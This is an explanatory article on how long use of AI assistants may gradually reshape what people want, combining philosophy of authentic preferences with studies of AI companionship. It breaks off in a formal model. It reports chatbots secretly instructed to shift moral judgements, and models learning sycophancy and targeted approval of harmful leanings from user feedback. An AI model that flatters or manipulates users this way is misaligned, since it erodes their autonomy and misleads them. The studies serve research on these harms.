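# Gradual preference shaping and adaptive preferences over long AI interaction

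## What does it mean for a preference to be a person's own?

Gradual preference shaping is a slow change in what a person wants, under a lasting influence and in steps too small to notice one by one. Here the influence is an AI system, such as a chatbot that someone talks to every day for years. Philosophers were debating similar changes long before chatbots, mostly under the name of adaptive preferences, which are preferences that have adjusted to the options a person has. In both cases, someone now wants something different and says so sincerely, but it is unclear whether the new preference is their own.

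### Preferences and values

A preference is a disposition to rank or choose one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as evaluations that belong to somebody and always compare one thing with another. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) that psychologists use "desire" for an attitude to a single object and "preference" for a comparison between alternatives. A person can want both to paint and to watch television, and their preference determines which they choose when they can't do both.

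A value is a lasting standard that a person uses to judge many options, including their own preferences. Someone who values loyalty, for example, will apply that standard to both friends and employers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes preferences as constructed from a person's reasons and values, rather than basic.

Work on AI often skips this distinction. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on making AI systems fit human values and finds that most don't define values and instead use preferences as a stand-in. This is a problem because a preference ranking doesn't show the reason behind it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career ahead of relationships. The ranking is the same whether it comes from the person's own ambition or from pressure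 by others.

The concerns on a person's mind at a given moment can also differ from what they value in general. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people used a language model as a thinking partner while making a judgment. Although the researchers' prompt named no values and told the model to leave the recommendation to the person, people's reported priorities shifted toward personal concerns. The shift had weakened by the next task, so it is hard to call it a change in their values.

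People have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker, for example, may wish not to want cigarettes. Franklin and colleagues add a less familiar kind, "preference-change preferences", which are about how one's preferences come about. Someone might be glad to have learned to love opera from a patient friend, but annoyed to find that an advertising campaign had caused the same love.

### The case of Ana

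In a hypothetical case, Ana discusses personal matters with her friends and wants to keep painting. She then starts talking to an AI assistant every day. Three years later, she discusses personal matters with the assistant, has stopped painting, and says she is content.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that after three weeks with an AI that flattered or agreed with them at the expense of good advice, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

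Ana could have got here in different ways:

- History A: her friends moved away, and the assistant was what remained.
- History B: her friends stayed. The assistant's developers had trained it on user approval, so that it learned to give the answers users liked, and it warmly approved of every evening she spent in.
- History C: the assistant offered her arguments and alternatives, and she weighed them for months.

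Ana ends up the same in all three histories. She spends her evenings the same way and gives the same answer when someone asks how she is. Suppose also that what she wants has really changed in each, so she doesn't secretly miss painting. Most people probably feel easier about C than about B and are unsure about A, but it is much harder to explain why.

### Behaviour, belief and wanting

Ana spends her evenings differently now, but that alone does not show that what she wants has changed. Suppose a good evening out with friends is worth 10 to her, an awkward one 0, and an evening in 6. If she thinks an evening out has an 80% chance of being good, going out is worth 8 on average, so she goes.

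Now suppose her friends move to another city. She values everything as she did before, but she stays in because her options have changed.

Suppose instead that her friends are still around but she comes to believe they find her tiring, and she puts the chance of a good evening at 50%. Going out is now worth 5, so she stays in. Her new belief has changed how she ranks the two plans, but she cares about good evenings with friends as much as before.

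Or suppose she still thinks the chance of a good evening out is 80%, but has come to value one at 7 instead of 10. Going out is then worth 5.6, and she stays in again, this time because what she wants has changed.

Ana's behavior looks the same to an observer in each case, but the cases differ in what would reverse the change. If only her options had changed, she returns to her old choice when her friends move back. If only her beliefs had changed, she returns to it when she learns that her friends enjoy her company after all. But if the evenings themselves have come to matter less to her, no such fact will bring the old choice back. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences calls preference change that runs through beliefs "doxastic" and change in a person's basic evaluations "valuational". A 1977 model by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey captures the doxastic kind. It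 holds fixed how good each complete outcome is for the person and calculates how her ranking of the options changes when she accepts a new fact.

Some economists have doubted that anything beyond this is necessary. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing are all compatible with stable underlying preferences, once we allow for changes in prices, incomes and information. If they were always right, the puzzle about Ana would mostly disappear, because we would only need to ask whether she had her facts straight and what she would have to give up for each option. But ordinary growing up is hard to explain this way. A child who loses interest in a favourite game has not simply discovered new facts about it. Self-restraint is also hard to explain, since it involves trying to change what one will want later. So it seems safe to assume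 that basic wants do sometimes change, though many apparent cases will turn out to be changes in belief or circumstance.

A person can also change inwardly while their behaviour stays the same. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that people could stick to their decision after reading an AI's answer and still hold the belief behind it more strongly or more weakly than before. Preferences raise a similar problem for regulators. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that the draft of the European Union's AI law covered only distorted behaviour, so a system could alter someone's preferences now, with harmful effects on behaviour much later, and escape the rules in the meantime. This gap is serious when a change takes three years, because Ana may have lost interest months before the day she puts her brushes away.

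Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour often comes first and helps to produce the preference. Ana might have started staying in because of a wet winter, and only later come to prefer it.

### Autonomy and ownership

Autonomy is governing one's life by motives that are one's own. It concerns a person's desires themselves, while freedom concerns whether the person can act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts the usual requirements for autonomy into two groups. Competency conditions cover abilities such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions concern whether the motives a person acts on are really theirs.

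A person can also be autonomous in general but not in one part of life. The usual example is an addicted smoker who runs the rest of their affairs well. Nothing about Ana suggests that she cannot think or plan, so the doubt is only about whether a couple of her preferences are authentic.

A preference is a person's own, or authentic, if it can rightly be taken to represent that person's view. When Ana says she would rather stay in, and the preference is authentic, her friends are entitled to treat it as her view of her life rather than as a symptom of something that happened to her. Theories differ on what makes a preference authentic.

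A preference can be a person's own even if outside influences shaped it. Everyone's preferences are shaped by parents, schools, friends, books, and the town they grew up in, so if outside influence were enough to disqualify a preference, nobody would have any of their own. But having a preference and being moved to act on it isn't enough to make it one's own, because brainwashing can also produce preferences that move people to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) compares the person to a political leader, who may hold office and sign orders while someone else has the power. Philosophers broadly agree that brainwashing and addiction leave a person in this position, but they disagree about why. That disagreement matters for Ana because her three years of pleasant conversation don't look much like brainwashing or addiction.

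### What depends on ownership

Consent depends partly on whether a person's preferences are their own. In *Autonomy*, a chapter on medical ethics, DeGrazia and Millum (2021) say that a person acts autonomously roughly when they act intentionally, with enough understanding and without controlling influences, and when they decided, or could have decided, in light of their own values. Suppose Ana agrees to let the assistant keep a permanent record of everything she tells it. She means to agree, she understands the terms, nobody is pressuring her, and the decision fits what she now cares about. Her agreement seems to meet these conditions, but the last one depends on her current values, which her conversations with the assistant may have formed. One could reply that the three years of conversations were a controlling influence, but whether they were is the point in dispute.

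A doubtful influence does not automatically cancel consent, either. DeGrazia and Millum describe a cancer patient who refuses chemotherapy until his medical team sends in a young doctor he is fond of, who reminds him of the daughter he never had. He agrees because he wants to please her. They consider this manipulation, and a wrong that needs justifying, but still think his consent is valid because he had the information and other good options. Lying to him would have made it invalid. So even if Ana's preference were not fully her own, it would take a further argument to show that her agreements don't count.

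Claims about welfare also depend on whether a person's preferences are their own. On one common view, people are better off the more their preferences are satisfied. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, object that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them. The obvious remedy is to correct the beliefs, but it is less clear what to do when a person has the facts and the worry is about the standards they use to judge them. The philosopher L. W. Sumner tried to address this by counting satisfaction with one's life as evidence of well-being only if it is informed and rests on values the person holds autonomously. On his view, we cannot treat Ana's statement that she is content as evidence of her well-being until we know whether the standards behind it are her own.

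Hawkins (2008), in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem*, doubts that Sumner's condition is adequate. One of her examples is Quoyle, from Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News*, who adores a wife who steals from him and insults him, even though he knows he could divorce her. Hawkins thinks that cases like his have deep psychological roots, which Sumner misses by concentrating on the social origins of people's values. If she is right, a preference could be a person's own by Sumner's standard and still be a poor guide to what is good for them.

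Whether a preference is a person's own also affects whether others may override it. Adults are normally entitled to run their own lives, even badly. The philosopher Joel Feinberg insisted on "a right to err, to be mistaken, to decide foolishly". If Ana's preference for the assistant is her own, a sister who deletes the app for Ana's sake is overriding a decision that was Ana's to make, whereas if it isn't, the sister has at least a partial excuse.

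Judging that a preference is not someone's own calls for care, because it invites other people to take over. A test so strict that most people's preferences fail it would leave almost everyone open to interference. A milder response to doubt is to check whether the choice is autonomous. DeGrazia and Millum argue that checking need not be disrespectful when there is real reason to wonder, especially if the choice could do severe harm. The sister could ask Ana about the painting before touching her phone.

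### Kinds of answer

On some accounts, whether a preference is a person's own depends on the mechanism that produced it. In Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences, for example, a preference is suspect when the person has scaled down their wants to fit the available options without noticing. On other accounts, it depends on what the person prefers (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* calls these accounts "substantive") or on whether the preference formed against an unjust background. On structural accounts, it depends only on whether the preference fits the person's current attitudes, for instance whether Ana endorses it when she thinks it over. On historical accounts, how she came to have the preference also matters, so two people with the same attitudes today could differ in whether those attitudes are their own.

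## Does long use of AI systems change what people want?

Each of these accounts assumes that Ana's preferences really changed, and her case is a concern only if an AI system could have changed them. There is now some experimental evidence that it could. After a few weeks of daily conversation with an AI system, more people say they would take a personal problem to one, and fewer say they would take it to a human. Shorter exchanges can change a moral or political judgement. But no experiment has lasted close to three years, and researchers have asked about much narrower preferences than Ana's.

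### Whom people turn to

The experiment closest to Ana's case is a 28-day trial that university researchers ran with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick a chatbot, a human or both, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

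The share who chose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who chose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. A large majority still wanted a human at the end. Nearly all the movement came from people whose conversations could turn personal:

| Assigned topic | Chose AI, day 1 → day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 → day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
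| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The trial had no group without AI, so the overall rise doesn't prove much by itself; people might have come to like chatbots more that month anyway. The non-personal group partly makes up for this, because its members also used ChatGPT every day and answered the same surveys, and their preferences hardly changed. Topics were assigned at random, so the personal conversations probably caused the difference between the groups. The personal group happened to be keener on AI at the start, but the analysis adjusts for that. The evidence that people turned away from humans is a bit weaker, because only the personal group's decline was clearly larger than the non-personal group's.

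Participants were also more likely to choose AI at the end if the chatbot had often validated their feelings or expressed affection for them. Nobody randomised how the chatbot talked, though, so people who were already growing fond of it may have prompted more of this behaviour.

Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, well over half are missing from the analysis, mostly because they skipped daily tasks or surveys. The results therefore describe people willing to keep going. All participants used GPT-4o, now an old model. The last measurement was on day 28, so nobody knows how long the new preferences lasted or whether people acted on them.

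Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which each participant had a single conversation. Participants thought of a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They then texted about it for five minutes with one of the two, assigned at random. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would pick an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

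Most participants preferred the AI from the start. By the paper's counts, about 68% of the people who got an AI had asked for one, and 70.1% wanted one afterwards, so five minutes with an AI barely changed the group's preference. Among those who talked to a stranger, about 62% had asked for an AI, but only 45.5% wanted one afterwards. The comparison is rough because the two questions were worded slightly differently. Still, most of the gap between the groups seems to come from people who found talking to a stranger better than they had feared. They rated their human partners as much less judgemental than they had expected. People who only talk to an AI have no chance to learn that strangers are less judgemental than they expect.

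The AI conversations did change what people believed. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the AI's emotional support about one point higher after the chat than they had expected beforehand, even if they had wanted a human. If that is why someone now picks an AI, they care about being heard as much as before but believe the AI is a better listener than they had thought. We can't tell whether participants in the 28-day trial changed in this way too or came to care less about confiding in humans, because the researchers asked only whom they would choose.

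### Moral and political judgements

People can choose to confide in a chatbot without their values changing. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to change the values themselves. They asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. Participants then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their minds, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral matters. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above the middle of the scale, and for strictness if it was below.

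The chatbot shifted ratings in both directions. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later, among the 47 people who came back. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 people contributed to that result. Ratings of the other four cases hardly changed.

The paper's summary slightly overstates this by describing the effects as growing over the two weeks, since the differences between the immediate and later ratings were not statistically significant. The size of the largest effect also differs between the summary and the main text, at 2.069 standard deviations in one and 2.269 in the other. The raw shift of about one and a half points on a nine-point scale gives a better idea of the size of the change than either of these figures, which make it sound enormous.

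The change in ratings could also be a statistical effect, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a less extreme one next, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. This chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so that ordinary drift would look like persuasion. The comparison cases might not reveal the drift, because their average started near the middle, where upward and downward changes cancel out. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule this explanation out, but the study had so few participants that the result needs repeating.

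Even if the finding holds up, it is doubtful that anyone's values changed. The researchers asked about the same cases each time, and the shift did not reliably extend to how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved. A more relaxed standard about favouritism should affect how someone judges a new case of it, and perhaps how harshly they would punish it. Teng and colleagues reply that punishment is a separate kind of judgement. That may be right, but the study would still show only changed verdicts on a handful of cases, which is less than the paper's title implies.

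An AI system can also shift people's opinions without conversing with them. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public questions, some with an AI that suggested how to finish their sentences and that the researchers had deliberately biased. On the death penalty, for example, it might complete "In my view" with a reason for abolition. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, including people who had accepted none of them. About three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

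The same suggestions had less effect when people read them as fixed text, so part of the influence seems to come from working the AI's view into their own writing. Warning people about the bias, before or afterwards, did not reduce its influence.

In both of these studies, researchers set out to influence people in a chosen direction. The studies show that people can be influenced this way, but not whether an ordinary assistant does it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the model had no instructions to influence people, and the shift in their priorities soon weakened.

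### What builds up with repetition

Gradual shaping takes more than one conversation, so it matters whether effects grow with repeated use. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One version of the chatbot had no information about them, another had access to their earlier conversations, and a third had their answers to a long questionnaire completed beforehand.

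People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and personalisation made no reliable difference. They also came to see it as more competent and more useful, and became more willing to take its advice. By the end, participants were more accepting of people seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots. The largest change was in how acceptable they found sharing intimate information with one. Personalisation did not speed up this growing acceptance, and people with the personalised versions ended up less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than people with the plain one.

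Repetition seems to matter more than personalisation for these outcomes, but the evidence for repetition is weaker. The researchers randomised personalisation, whereas everyone in the study used AI for five days. Some of the rise could therefore have come from answering the same questions every day or from getting used to the study.

After five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Those who had used the plain version or the one with memory also reported less comfort in asking humans than before the study, while the questionnaire group did not. The difference was clear for experts but only borderline for friends. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on survey answers comes across as a machine, so people are less inclined to replace a friend with it. This explanation is a guess. If it is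 right, people can get advice from an AI every day without becoming more reluctant to ask other people.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make some versions warmer and more "relationship-seeking" and others cooler and more formal. The warm versions joked, talked about their supposed feelings and expressed interest in the user. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

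At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet at the end of the month, people who had used these versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used the cool ones. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. Talking about emotional matters instead of politics also increased this inclination by 7.5 points, which fits the split by topic in the OpenAI trial. As in the DeepMind study, giving the AI a memory of earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes.

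Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", a pattern also seen in addiction. They estimate that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, and that wanting and liking rose together for 45%.

People wanted more AI company even as their enjoyment of it fell, and they found the warm versions no more helpful than the cool ones. If they had wanted more because they had learned how good it was, their enjoyment should not have fallen. This suggests that their wants changed independently of their beliefs about the AI.

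There are two reasons for caution. First, the warm versions were still somewhat more engaging at the end, so it was understandable that people wanted more of them. Second, Kirk and colleagues measured "wanting" in individuals by how sad they felt when conversations ended, and most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. They could have been sad about losing access without wanting to use the AI more.

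The month of conversations did not detectably improve emotional or social health. This makes it harder to defend the new wants as good for people, although four weeks is a short time to see a benefit.

Repeated use can also change how people feel about alternatives to AI, such as the company of other people. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,364 people either used no AI or discussed personal decisions with one that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. People with the agreeable AI spent as much time with others as those with the neutral one, but were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact, rating their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70.

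The likely reason is that people compared the chatbot with the people in their lives. Those who used the neutral AI felt clearly better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, but with the agreeable AI that advantage almost disappeared. The smaller the advantage, the less satisfied people were with human company. If something similar happened to Ana, an evening with her friends could have lost some of its appeal even if they did nothing differently.

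The effect is small, and the researchers had chosen topics where flattery could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship or keep neglecting one's sleep. The comparison was with a neutral AI, so the result concerns flattery rather than AI use in general. The shift towards asking the AI for advice appeared early in the three weeks and then stayed about the same, so it is not obviously an example of slow drift, although participants' feeling of being understood by the chatbot kept growing.

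### A year of use, and two weeks without

The longest study provides much weaker evidence about causes. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had initially used the app intensively were more likely to be using it for companionship at the second survey, even after the analysis accounted for how they had first used it. This could be because heavy use gradually turned into attachment, or because some people were always going to become attached.

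People who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. But the researchers measured in-person contact only in that survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced in-person contact or lonely people turned to chatbots. The links were also weak. And 63% of the original participants were missing from the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Those who returned had been less intensive users and less happy at the start, and the analysis can only partly correct for these differences.

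Not everyone was on a path towards more AI, either. Of the 439 who answered again, 108 had stopped using the app altogether.

A better way to study long use is to take AI away from existing users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks rather than companionship.

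The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation. They also saw more people in person, and this difference grew over the two weeks. Some said they had asked family or colleagues for things they would normally have asked an AI for, such as a recipe. Loneliness fell more among people with older ChatGPT accounts, but how many minutes they used it each day made no difference. That would fit a habit that forms over years, but people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

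These results are somewhat uncertain. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than out of the two-week group (14%), and about a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group had broken the ban at some point. Participants also knew which group they were in. All of them had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the most attached users probably never signed up.

The experiment offers encouraging but limited evidence that these changes are reversible. When the researchers removed the AI, people quickly went back to asking each other for things, so their social habits were easy to recover. But because the AI was no longer available, the result doesn't show whom people would rather ask when they can ask either. If Ana's assistant shut down and she rang her old friends, she might still prefer the assistant.

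The period after participants got their AI back was a better test. Two weeks into it, those who had gone without AI for longer were still less lonely than the others and reported using AI less. But the usage records that some participants shared showed no clear difference between the groups. So there is fair evidence that some social effects of AI use can be reversed, at least for a while, but little evidence about whether the underlying preferences also return to what they were.

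### Preferences over weeks, values over years

Most of these studies ran for days or weeks and measured whom people would consult or how they judged a particular case or issue. None measured whether participants still cared about a pursuit such as painting. The DeepMind study perhaps came closest to measuring values, because it found changes in how acceptable participants thought it was for people in general to confide in a chatbot or befriend one. But those attitudes concern chatbots, and the researchers measured them after five days.

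Short-term results can't safely be extended over years by assuming a constant rate of change. If the share of people choosing AI in the OpenAI trial kept rising by 6.5 percentage points every four weeks, it would reach 100% within ten months, which obviously won't happen. The change might level off after a month, fade as the novelty wears off, or continue slowly in people who keep having personal conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise say that their three-week results could intensify or level off over months or years.

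To settle this question, a study would have to track AI users' broader commitments for years, ideally comparing them with those of similar people who don't use AI. Zhao and colleagues point out that such people are becoming harder to find.

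## How can an AI system change what its user wants without anyone intending it?

In the 28-day ChatGPT trial, participants' preferences shifted towards AI although the researchers had not told them whom to confide in. Ana's preferences could shift too, in several ways that tend to reinforce one another. Developers also train many assistants on people's approval, which can make such shifts more likely even if no developer wants them.

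### Ease, repetition and approval

An AI system can change what its user wants by making some activities easier than others. Calling a friend takes a little nerve, and the friend may be busy, while the assistant answers immediately at any hour. Suppose Ana is as fond of her friends as ever but talks to the assistant instead on evenings when she is tired. After some months she is out of practice at arranging to meet people, and her friends have stopped expecting her to call, so seeing them takes more effort than it used to. Franklin and colleagues put these links into a causal framework in which people's surroundings and skills affect what they do, what they do changes their surroundings and skills, and people on average come to prefer activities they find easy. Ana may therefore come to want to see her friends less, even though at first only her options had changed.

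Repeated exposure can change what a user wants because people tend to like things better as they become familiar, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. The first time Ana tells a chatbot about a quarrel, it may feel odd. By the fiftieth time it feels normal, and telling a person may have started to feel odd. Franklin and colleagues also list other people's habits and opinions among the influences on preference. If Ana talks to the chatbot more than to anyone else, she might begin to take her sense of what is normal from its replies, though that is a guess.

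An assistant's approval can strengthen an inclination the user already has. For example, a user named Ana mentions that she might skip a dinner, and the assistant replies that she sounds as if she needs the rest. She feels less doubtful, stays in, and has a pleasant enough evening. Next time she states her preference more confidently, which gives the assistant a clearer opinion to agree with. Because the assistant has not suggested anything new, she has little reason to suspect that it influenced her.

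Each of those replies may also be reasonable. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with someone is often right, because their claim is true or their preference is genuine. They count agreement as sycophancy only when the situation calls for correction or resistance. That standard works well for a false claim about medicine, but it is harder to apply to Ana, who may really have needed the rest on most of those evenings, even if a good friend would have said something by the thirtieth.

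### Handing over judgements

An assistant can also take over decisions its user used to make. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. In some, users asked whether a partner or relative was in the wrong, and Claude gave a firm verdict on the person's character without asking what the user cared about. In others, users asked Claude to write a romantic message, apparently sent it with few changes, and came straight back for the next one.

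Someone who regularly asks an assistant for help with decisions gets less practice at working out what they think. The next decision is harder to make alone, so they ask again and rely more on the standards in the assistant's answers. Eventually they may adopt those standards, or have no settled view to compare them with. A few users noticed a mismatch after sending a message Claude had written, and said things like "it wasn't me".

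Sharma and colleagues found severe cases of this sort in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, although they were more common in conversations about relationships. They studied each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether anyone's judgement weakened over months. They also don't treat every lost skill as a harm. Someone with satellite navigation can forget how to steer by the stars and be no worse off. Losing the ability to tell what matters to you is more serious, because you need that ability to decide which others you can do without.

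### Learning a preference and serving it

An assistant that remembers its user can create a feedback loop. Suppose Ana spends three quiet evenings at home, and the assistant saves a note that she likes quiet evenings. It then suggests a film rather than a phone call. She picks the film, partly because the assistant suggested it, and her choice strengthens the stored record of her taste. If watching films alone also makes her like it more, the next suggestion will suit her even better.

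Franklin and colleagues describe a loop like this in recommender systems, the software that picks videos or posts for people. The companies that run these systems want clicks, purchases or time on the site, and changes in users' tastes are a side effect. Ruan (2026) observes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create. If so, Ana's approval of nearly everything the assistant suggests is weak evidence that it understood her to begin with.

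Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested one step in this loop. They gave 14 language models messages designed to invite undue agreement, with or without a paragraph describing the supposed user. Placing a matching description just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by between 0.3 and 21.4 points in individual models. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the models were probably responding to the fit between the description and the message.

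The users in that experiment were fictional, and each model gave a single reply, so it couldn't show whether the agreement strengthens anyone's preference. The DeepMind and British experiments are less worrying on this point, because a chatbot's memory made little difference to the real people in them. Nobody has yet followed the whole process, from a stored preference to a stronger one, in people who use an assistant for years.

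### Training on approval

Developers can train an assistant to flatter users without intending to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same message and choose the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce more answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn this preference and the chatbot's training can amplify it.

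Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when that happens. In an idealised version of the training, the probability of giving answer y to message x becomes

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y))

Here π_base is the chatbot before this stage of training, r is the reward model's score, and β measures how hard the developers push for high scores. Suppose a user says something false, the chatbot agrees half the time, and agreeing answers score one point higher than correcting ones. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, so the chatbot agrees 73% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 88% of the time, even though the raters' preference for agreement hasn't changed. A chatbot that initially agreed only 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time at β = 1, so starting out accurate gives some protection.

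To find out how often reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and compared the scores of 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers selected answers by score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. Training on ratings can therefore make a chatbot more willing to flatter people or more willing to correct them.

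Raters may favour agreement less than this suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human ratings and compared how often the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one with how often it was less agreeable. The winning answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, but the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. The worrying exception was Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote for the answer they like better. When a user there made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap in favour of agreement was 23.4 points. In a collection from annotators in five countries, the gap for such claims was slightly negative.

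So the explanation that people reward flattery and chatbots learn to flatter is too simple. Shapira's formula shows how a slight preference for flattery in people's ratings could matter if developers optimize hard enough for those ratings, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training models on the ratings they collected.

Replacing human raters with AI ones does not necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Its criteria for supportiveness penalised answers that challenged the user's position. The researchers then trained copies of a small model, each on criteria that promoted one of 20 such values or its opposite. The copies trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for those trained on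 the opposites. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked the values because they were likely to produce it. With randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. Still, the study shows how someone who asks for a supportive assistant can accidentally get a slightly more sycophantic one.

Ratings from an assistant's own users are closer to Ana's case. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's chatbot to earn more of the heart symbols that users can attach to a reply. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them than the ordinary one. Its tone became more positive and bubbly, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the training favoured hearts too strongly, the model also began adding goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often give a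 heart when a conversation ends warmly. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a small and probably unusual set of reactions shaped how the chatbot treated everyone.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release. It began withdrawing the update three days later. This is the company's own early assessment, and it does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But OpenAI clearly did not intend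 the result, and its usual checks, which relied partly on whether users were pleased, missed it.

Flattery that only some users receive would be even harder to catch. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. Some of these users gave good ratings to replies that endorsed their harmful leanings, and the models learned to give such replies. Even when only 2% of the users did this, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else. The experiment involved no real people, so it shows that such training can produce targeted approval, but not that it has done so in a product.

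Not every reward model favours the routes described above. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, using conversations in which users invited the assistant to decide for them or confirm their beliefs. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often the assistant did so. Training an assistant with this reward model therefore might not cause the problem, but would not correct it.

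### A model in which the scoring changes

All of this training treats a person's approval as a fixed target, as if Ana would score a given reply the same way in her third year as in her first. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes actions step by step and tries to collect the highest total reward. Their dynamic-reward version lets the person who does the scoring change along the way. Formally, it is a tuple, or ordered list, of five parts:

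M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of possible states of the world outside the person, such as whether Ana's friends are in town.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in. Each one, written θ, covers everything that affects how she scores things, including her preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI system.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability that the world and the person will be in given states at the next step, based on their present states and the system's action.
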